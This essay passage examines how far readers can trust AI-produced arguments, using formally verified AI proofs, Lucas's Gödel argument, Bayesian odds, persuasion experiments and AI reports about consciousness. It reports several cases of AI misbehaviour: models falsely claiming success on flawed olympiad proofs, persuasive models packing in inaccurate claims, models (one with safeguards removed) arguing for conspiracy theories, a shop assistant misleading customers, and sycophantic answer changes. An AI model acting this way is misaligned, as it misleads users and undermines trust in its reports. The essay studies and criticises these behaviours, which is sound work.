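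Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer could translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case. They argue that the task is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which Turing proved no program can always do. Their claim is about the worst cases, so a mathematician can still check nine lines about the zeta function. But people read mathematical papers for their methods as well as their theorems, and a Lean proof that reaches the same theorem by another route is little help to a reader who wants the original method.

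In late October OpenAI claimed another result, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. It described this as part of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Peter Woit (2026), in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objects that the official description of the problem excludes the kind of existence proof OpenAI produced, unless someone also establishes further properties of the theory. Woit is a fierce critic of the announcement, but anyone with the training can check his objection by comparing the description with the Lean statement. If he is right, the Lean check confirmed a different theorem from the one required for the prize.

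The zeta result has had more scrutiny. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had unpacked the proof by 19 October. According to kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, Alexander Dunn, whose earlier techniques contributed to the work, said he believed a companion manuscript with the weaker bound of 11/12 was correct.

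Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the whole Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. If the hypothesis is true, no zero has a real part above 7/8, so OpenAI's conclusion about the zeta function is true as well. This doesn't show that OpenAI's argument is valid. Kempe's argument for the four-colour theorem was invalid even though the theorem is true.

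Alpöge's proof is a much more extreme case than the one that worried Tymoczko. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, it came with no ordinary paper, only 17 million lines of Lean. Reading one line per second for eight hours a day would take about twenty months. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Yet within about a day, after several independent checkers had accepted the proof, two organisations that develop Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their declaration that they have full confidence in it.

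The people who certified the proof did not have to follow the mathematics. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* describes how Sutherland checked that it proved the Riemann Hypothesis as Mathlib defines it and assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. If Alpöge had released 17 million lines of ordinary prose instead, nobody could have been as confident in the proof within a day, or perhaps at all.

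### Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a mind can see truths no machine could prove. He based the argument on a theorem Gödel published in 1931.

A formal system consists of axioms and rules that a program could apply. Gödel's theorem covers any formal system S that includes basic arithmetic. Gödel showed how to write a sentence G of arithmetic that is true if and only if S can't prove G. Suppose S could prove G. Since S can also verify that proof, it would prove that G is provable, which contradicts G. So if S is consistent, it can't prove G, and G is therefore true.

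Lucas argued that a machine that proves theorems amounts to some system S, which has a sentence G that the machine can't prove. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true, so the person isn't that machine. Every other such machine has its own sentence G, so Lucas concluded that minds can't be machines.

Hilary Putnam had already identified the gap in 1960, in response to a similar argument. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* S is consistent, then G is true. S can prove this conditional too. Computers have also checked proofs of Gödel's theorem, starting with Natarajan Shankar's in 1986. To know that G is true, the person needs to know that S is consistent, and she can't learn that by following Gödel's reasoning.

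Nearly all mathematicians are confident that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent. But a programmer can add the statement that they are consistent to the machine's axioms, and the machine will then prove G from the enlarged set. Lucas answered that the enlarged machine has a new sentence that it can't prove. This is true, but a person has to know that the enlarged system is consistent to see that the new sentence is true. Nobody could even write down the axioms of a system rich enough to produce all the mathematics that a human mind can, let alone see that they are consistent.

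People aren't especially good at seeing whether even a short list of axioms is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years on a system for arithmetic in which Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in 1902. Even Gödel, who understood consistency deeply, wrote down a few axioms about positive properties that contradict one another, and a program found the contradiction.

Lucas thought that a mind must be consistent, because an inconsistent machine would prove everything, including 2 + 2 = 5, and people don't believe everything. He compared people's contradictions to the malfunctions of a machine, since people tend to correct them when someone points them out. However, a person can hold two contradictory beliefs and never combine them. A programmer could also program a machine to withdraw one of its axioms when it derives a contradiction. Such a machine wouldn't prove everything either, and it would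 be no better able than a person to know in advance that its axioms are consistent.

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded more cautiously that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are mathematical problems of a certain kind that the human mind can never solve. He favoured the first possibility, but didn't claim that his theorem establishes it.

The theorem also limits what people can prove about a proof assistant. Two of the programs that checked Alpöge's work come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. But no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so a proof that Lean's rules never lead to a contradiction has to assume something those rules can't prove. Mathematicians trust the rules because they understand them and because years of heavy use have produced no contradiction. Someone doing mathematics by hand has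 much the same grounds for trusting her axioms.

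## Machine arguments that must be taken on trust

A proof assistant such as Lean can check a proof about prime numbers, but most everyday arguments can't be written in a form it can check. Suppose Ines inherits an unsigned landscape and asks a chatbot whether it is by a certain 17th-century Dutch painter. She uploads photographs, and the chatbot writes three pages arguing that it is, citing an entry in an old auction catalogue, the way the painter painted leaves, and a blue he favoured. Ines can look up the catalogue entry, but she can't judge whether the leaves match the painter's style, and she doesn't know what a specialist would have mentioned that the chatbot left out.

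She can judge the argument by its content, as she would a proof, in which case it doesn't matter who wrote it. She can also treat the argument's existence as evidence, as she would an expert's nod. The strength of that evidence depends on what the chatbot would have written if somebody else had painted the landscape. In practice she will check what she can and take the rest on trust.

### What a convincing case is worth

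Suppose Ines starts out thinking that the landscape is as likely as not to be by this painter, and that the chatbot produces a case she finds convincing for 90 per cent of the paintings that are his and 30 per cent of those that aren't. Given 100 paintings of each kind, it would produce 120 convincing cases, 90 of them for paintings that are his. So once she has read a convincing case, the chance that the landscape is his is 75 per cent.

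Now suppose the second figure is 85 per cent instead of 30. Then 90 of the 175 convincing cases are right, so the chance is about 51 per cent and she has learned almost nothing.

In general, if *a* is the probability of a convincing case when the claim is true, and *b* is the probability of one when it is false, then

odds after reading = odds before reading × a/b.

The ratio is 3 for the first chatbot and about 1.06 for the second. Both argue equally well for true claims and differ only in how often they make a convincing case for a false one. When a reader can't check the arguments, truth-tracking amounts to this difference. Nozick's two conditions describe the extreme case, in which *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. If *a* and *b* are equal, the argument gives the reader no evidence about the claim, however good it sounds.

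Her starting point matters too. If only one such landscape in twenty is by this painter, a convincing case from the better chatbot raises the chance from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent. Failure to make a convincing case is also evidence. If the odds were even at the start, a failure by the better chatbot would lower the chance to 12.5 per cent, but a failure by the other would lower it only to 40 per cent.

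If five convincing cases from the better chatbot were independent attempts, they would turn even odds into 243 to 1, but answers from the same model tend to contain the same mistakes.

To find out *b*, someone has to give the system false claims as well as true ones and compare the results, which few studies do. Ines can't find it out by reading the three pages more carefully.

### Proofs and papers that experts marked

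In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Ivo Petrov and colleagues had experts mark proofs that leading models wrote for the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the marks, and every other model earned less than 5 per cent. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models consistently claimed success. Because they did so for good and bad proofs alike, readers could not use the claim to tell which proofs were good.

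Models have improved greatly since then. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and by late 2026 models were helping to settle open problems. A proof from a current model is therefore much more likely to be right, but a wrong one may not look any different. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts and later withdrew three of them.

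Outside mathematics, even experts may disagree about whether an argument succeeds. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. Researchers who had written the original papers, and so knew the questions unusually well, then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one a 2 and the other a 1.

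The agents had run hundreds of experiments without help, and the researchers found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented results, but the agents drew faulty conclusions from them. One agent was looking for a signal inside a model that would reveal when new data differ from the data the model was built for. It tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". A reader could have confirmed every number in the agent's paper and still accepted a conclusion that the numbers don't support.

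Automatic reviewers flagged many of the same faults but were more lenient, and one recommended accepting early drafts. The agents' own reviewing program never accepted a draft, but it mostly returned "weak reject" for work that the human judges rejected outright. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the program distinguishes good papers from bad ones or just rejects everything.

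Two papers are far too few to give a success rate, although a second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way. The judges knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Expert verdicts aren't perfectly reliable either. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

### Persuasion and accuracy

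Most people who read a machine's argument know less about its subject than these judges did. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what persuades such readers in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. The researchers had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, who rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation. They also used a model with web search to check 466,769 of the models' factual claims. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

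The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to provide facts and evidence. This instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be persuasive. It also made the most persuasive models less accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate under this instruction and 78 per cent under others. In the settings the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, a conversation contained about 22 checkable claims, of which 29.7 per cent, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. The averages across the study were 5.6 claims and 16 per cent, or about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

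When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive, so the false claims may not be what persuaded people. Perhaps a model that has to produce many facts quickly gets more of them wrong.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the number of claims matters a great deal. It compared models with several groups of people, including 56 elite competitive debaters who had each spent about eight hours on paid research. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held the models to the length and speed of human messages, they made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

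Across the groups in this study, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for only 75 per cent. Listeners could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of just 0.05 with the listener's sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with the feeling of having learned a lot. If Ines finishes the three pages feeling well informed, that feeling is a sign that they contain many claims, but little evidence that the claims are true.

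Neither study measures *b*, because whether the government should adopt a policy is usually not a plain question of fact. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to doing so. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. A fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories false.

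In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised participants' belief in a theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between the two effects could easily be due to chance. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than those against. The ordinary version of GPT-4o gave similar results in the second experiment. On average, then, how much an argument changed someone's belief did not indicate whether the argument was right.

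Very large changes were more informative. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, and 7 per cent when it argued for it. If the two groups were the same size, about 70 per cent of those who moved that far would have moved away from the theory.

A system can also keep *b* low by declining to argue for false claims. In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It then argued against the theories in 99.5 per cent of the cases where it was told to, and for them in 85.2 per cent. If we treat all the theories as false, knowing only that it argued its assigned side raises the chance that this side is right from 50 to about 54 per cent.

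Models differ a great deal in this respect. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in only 21.4 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to, and usually argued against it instead. If it always argues against false theories when asked, the same calculation gives 82 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.6 promoted the theories 88 to 97 per cent of the time, so for them the result is only slightly above 50 per cent. Developers have since released newer models, which would need separate tests.

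Even when GPT-4o was instructed to use only accurate arguments, its case for a conspiracy theory raised belief in that theory by about 4.6 points. It could still mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

### A model arguing about its own consciousness

Ines could in principle find out who painted her landscape, but if she asks the chatbot whether it is conscious, meaning whether it has any experiences, nobody can check the answer.

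A language model learns from text by people who describe their feelings, so we should expect it to describe feelings whether or not it has any. Its developers can then train it to deny having them, to claim them, or to answer that nobody knows. Suppose a model denies being conscious in 99 conversations out of 100 after such training. As far as anyone can tell, the same training would have produced the same denials in a conscious model, so *a* and *b* are both 0.99. Someone who thought there was a one in ten chance that the model was conscious should still put the chance at one in ten after reading its denial. A claim to be conscious would be equally uninformative from a model trained to make it.

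The wording of a question can also determine a model's answer. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced that the company's model LaMDA was sentient. He had asked it a question that assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient. David Chalmers reports that when someone put the question to another model, GPT-3, with the word "not" added, it generated a reply agreeing that it was not sentient.

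The model's reply may still contain an argument worth judging. For example, the argument "Consciousness requires a living body; I have no living body; so I am not conscious" is valid. Engineers can confirm the second premise, and the first is a theory that philosophers dispute. But if the model writes "I have looked inward and found no feelings", a reader has no evidence for this except the model's statement.

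To make such reports informative, Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner suggested in 2017 that developers prevent a system from learning how people talk about consciousness, and then test whether it readily grasps ideas such as leaving one's body or surviving death. This would lower *b*, since the system couldn't be repeating its training text. But a model trained on ordinary writing has already been exposed to a great deal about such ideas, and its training text is full of behaviour that people would take as a sign of feeling. Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews call this the "gaming problem".

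David Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel object that the test also has an "audience problem". The test is meant for people who doubt that a machine's architecture could support consciousness, and they would have the same reason to doubt that passing the test shows consciousness.

In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023), Ethan Perez and Robert Long propose training a model to answer many questions about itself whose answers researchers can check, while avoiding training that pushes it towards any particular answer about consciousness. Researchers would then test whether its reports stay consistent across contexts and between similar models, and whether its internal activity supports them. Perez and Long hope that a model that learns to report accurately on checkable matters would also report accurately on any experience it has, though they discuss several reasons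 why it might not.

The extension is the weak point, because a model could learn to report accurately on its own habits and still answer questions about feelings by imitating people. Blandfort and Pawar's result is not encouraging, since training a model on its own record helped it predict the habit that the training covered. Lindsey could show that some of a model's reports depended on its internal state because he had inserted a known concept, but nobody knows what to insert or remove to change whether a model is conscious. The proposal might establish that a model reports accurately on other things. That would be some reason to give more weight to what it says about its feelings, but no one could calculate how much more.

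### Accounts of when to defer

People often accept what doctors or mechanics tell them without being able to check it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks when it would be rational to treat a machine the same way. Some philosophers, including Goldman, hold that an epistemic authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for them. Rico Hauswald's account requires only that the authority be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge, so a machine could be an authority even if it believes nothing.

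Christoph Jäger's definition also concerns the person who relies on the authority. A source is an authority for Ines on Dutch painting if she *correctly* believes that it is able and prepared to help her reach the truth about the subject, and if it is able because it is in a much better position than she is. After its training, Liang and colleagues' shop assistant was better informed than its customers, but it wasn't an authority for them because it often misled them and so wasn't prepared to help them reach the truth.

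Philosophers disagree about how to treat an authority's verdict. Linda Zagzebski holds that it should *replace* one's own reasons. The usual argument for this appeals to track records. Suppose a specialist gets 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions right, a layperson gets 70 per cent right, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 32 per cent of the questions, and when they do, the specialist will be right about 89 per cent of the time. A layperson who sometimes overrules the specialist will usually make things worse.

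Lange thinks this policy is especially risky with machines. A system can have an excellent record and still miss a consideration that the user has noticed, and it may show none of the hesitation that would warn her. If it gives only a verdict, she also discards her own reasons and gets none in return. He proposes treating the output as one strong reason among others. By default she should defer, but she should withhold or reconsider if

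- the question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees; or
- she has reasons of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

When none of these conditions holds, the advice is much the same as Zagzebski's. The last condition is the easiest to abuse, because people who are wrong also tend to think they have noticed something the expert missed. In the example, the layperson is right in only 11 per cent of disagreements. Lange suggests giving the system the missing information and asking again. That would help if the system weighs the new information, but a sycophantic system may change its answer just because the user objected.

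He thinks few current systems meet the standard. Medical imaging programs that work in a narrow field and have been through clinical trials come closest. Unless someone has tested the chatbot on Dutch landscapes, it fails the first condition, and that alone is reason for Ines not to defer to it.

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, turn from the user to the system. These researchers at Google propose three conditions for trusting a machine as a source of knowledge:

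- *demonstrable competence*: it has passed tests in the relevant field, can tell established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and stays accurate as the facts change;
- *falsifiability*: it sets out its evidence and reasoning so that others can audit them, and states what would show its conclusion to be wrong;
- *virtuous behaviour*: it avoids false statements, admits the limits of its knowledge and revises its views when the evidence changes.

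Judging a machine's virtue by its behaviour, whatever is going on inside it, avoids the dispute over whether machines have beliefs. But it requires tests in which honest and dishonest systems would behave differently.

The demand for an audit trail is harder to meet. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may be a plausible story about an answer it reached some other way. They also cite research in which people relied too heavily on a system because it gave explanations. Hackenburg's results add to this worry, since a longer explanation contains more claims.

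Stating what would refute the conclusion is more useful, because the reader can test the conclusion without trusting any of the model's claims about itself. Suppose Ines reads in the chatbot's answer that Prussian blue in the original paint would rule out her painter. She can confirm from a reference book that nobody made that pigment until the early 1700s, then send a paint sample to a laboratory.

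### Checks that a reader can make

Ines should check the premises separately from the conclusion, using sources other than the chatbot. The auction catalogue may have no such entry, or the entry may describe a different landscape. But true premises can still mislead, as the experiments on conspiracy theories showed. For example, the painter may have favoured that blue, but forty of his contemporaries may have favoured it too.

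To find out what the three pages omit, she can ask for the opposite case, ideally in a new conversation and without saying which answer she hopes for. Costello and colleagues provide some evidence that hearing the other side helps. In their first experiment, after the model had argued for a conspiracy theory, a second conversation rebutted its false claims, and people ended up believing the theory 5.8 points less than they had at the start. In the fourth experiment, when the model had argued against the theory, corrections left people's beliefs in place. However, the researchers had told people in the first group that the model had misled them, and the second conversation corrected the model's claims rather than advocating for the other side. The experiments didn't test how people choose between two equally determined advocates.

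If the chatbot's arguments for both sides convince Ines, she has learned that its skill in arguing is no guide on this question. Its opinion may still be worth something, just as a barrister who could argue either side may still give a sound opinion when a client asks for one.

To find out how far to trust its opinion, she could test it on ten paintings by her painter and ten by others, asking the same neutral question each time. Specialists should have settled who painted them, and preferably it won't have read about them. If it argues convincingly that her painter made nine of the first ten and three of the others, her best estimates of *a* and *b* are 90 and 30 per cent, which gives the 75 per cent she wanted to assume at the beginning. But three out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. Even if the 90 per cent is exact, the chance that the landscape is by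 her painter could be from 58 to 93 per cent. She would need many more paintings to narrow that range, and asking a specialist would probably be easier.
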